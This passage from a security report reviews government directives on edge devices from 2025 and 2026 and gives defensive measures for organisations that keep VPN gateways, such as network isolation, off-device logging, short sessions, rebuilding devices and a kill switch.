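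Separate accounts would have made the BRICKSTORM intrusions much harder, because the attackers probably relied on captured passwords. The passwords stolen from Pulse Secure gateways in 2019 would not have worked on the second path.

A second access path adds administrative work. ASD points out that a central login system lets an organisation cancel all of a person's access at once. With two systems, someone has to remember to cancel access on the second as well when an employee leaves. The small team that runs the second path also becomes a target, and a path that few people use may get less attention than the main one.

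For industrial systems, CISA and its partners describe a form of remote access that uses one-way hardware. One channel carries keystrokes and mouse movements in, and another carries screen images out. Staff on site can use a timed physical switch to set how long remote access stays on. The switch would suit a weight store because a remote attacker could not operate it. The screen channel is less suitable because an attacker could use it to extract a good deal of data unless the weight store has its own egress limit.

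### Directives and guidance on edge devices, 2025 and 2026

Governments have encouraged alternatives but have also kept issuing orders about the devices already in use. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* required federal agencies to find all their Cisco ASA and Firepower devices, collect forensic evidence and check for a break-in. It also required them to disconnect models Cisco no longer supported and upgrade the rest.

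The next month, CISA issued a directive on devices made by F5, after F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had copied some of its source code. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, then asked providers to look for the same devices in those services (*Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025). The request matters to customers of cloud brokers because they may remove their own edge devices and still depend on the provider's.

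In February 2026, CISA followed with a directive to US federal agencies on edge devices that no longer receive updates, and urged other organisations to act too. Agencies have three months to list the devices, a year to replace those already out of support, and 18 months to remove all they have identified, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The directive would have helped owners of Ivanti's old version 9, which attackers exploited in 2025, but it does not address zero-days in supported devices, which account for most of the campaigns since 2019.

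In its guide, ASD says zero-trust designs reduce reliance on edge devices, but organisations still need to secure those devices. It adds that organisations often do not know what they have at the edge of their networks. In a two-month study, ASD found 212,000 edge devices among the 17.9 million Australian devices visible on the internet. The guide is one of a set of allied publications on edge devices that NCSC New Zealand (2025) listed in February 2025.

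### Measures for those who keep a gateway

Many organisations will keep their gateway for years. Citrix's *Containing threat actors at the edge* (2026), written for customers facing well-resourced attackers, recommends assuming that an attacker will get past the device. Citrix published it on 4 August, about a month before the earliest known attacks through the September flaws. Citrix has an interest in presenting edge attacks as a problem for every vendor, and it promotes its own monitoring and firewall products, but its main recommendations agree with those of government agencies.

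#### Keep administrators' accounts away from it

Citrix advises placing the gateway in its own network zone and blocking any connection it does not need, especially to domain controllers. If the gateway must query the directory, ASD recommends an alert whenever the gateway's service account contacts any other machine. That alert could have revealed several of the intrusions in which attackers used this account to explore the network. Administrators should not log in to powerful accounts through the gateway, and they should manage the device itself from a separate internal network.

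#### Send logs elsewhere

The gateway should send its logs to another system as events occur, and should hold no password that would let it change or delete them there. ASD adds that a separate firewall should restrict this connection so that an intruder cannot use it to get into the log system. Citrix advises treating a sudden stop in the logs as a security event. Citrix's scheduled scans for altered files are off by default. Citrix warns that the scan results are leads for an investigation and do not prove that a device is clean.

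#### Keep sessions short

A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it expires after a few hours. Shorter sessions would have left fewer usable tokens in the Citrix Bleed attacks. Administrators also need a tested script that ends every type of session at once.

#### Rebuild after exposure

CISA's *Rebuild Citrix NetScaler Appliances* (2025) recommends rebuilding a NetScaler device from a clean copy of the software if investigators find a web shell or backdoor on it.

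An organisation that expects state attackers has reason to rebuild its gateway even if it finds no evidence of a break-in, because intruders have often removed their traces. CISA warns that rebuilding interrupts access to applications, so a spare device helps. The saved configuration also needs checking, because it may contain the attacker's changes. Citrix recommends comparing the backup's date with the likely period of the break-in. After an intrusion as long as those in the BRICKSTORM cases, there may be no backup old enough to trust, and it would be safer to restore the settings from a written record of what they should be.

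#### Practise working without it

Citrix recommends a "kill switch", an agreed procedure for cutting off outside access during a serious attack. The organisation decides who may use it and tests it before an emergency. That person must be reachable outside working hours, because both NetScaler emergencies of early autumn 2026 began on a Friday. In the second, customers began reporting attacks on fully patched devices (Greig, 2026, *US, Australia warn of latest Citrix vulnerability after NetScaler advisory*). Citrix published its advisory on Saturday evening, and CISA issued an order on Sunday.

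The rehearsal should include switching the gateway off for a working day. In January 2020 one Dutch government body found out how much depended on its Citrix servers only when it switched them off. Security staff and a few engineers need another way in, preferably through a different vendor's product, which ASD also suggests considering as protection against problems with a single vendor. This emergency route should stay off until someone needs it. Everyone else can work from an office or wait, provided managers have already agreed how long the organisation can operate like this.
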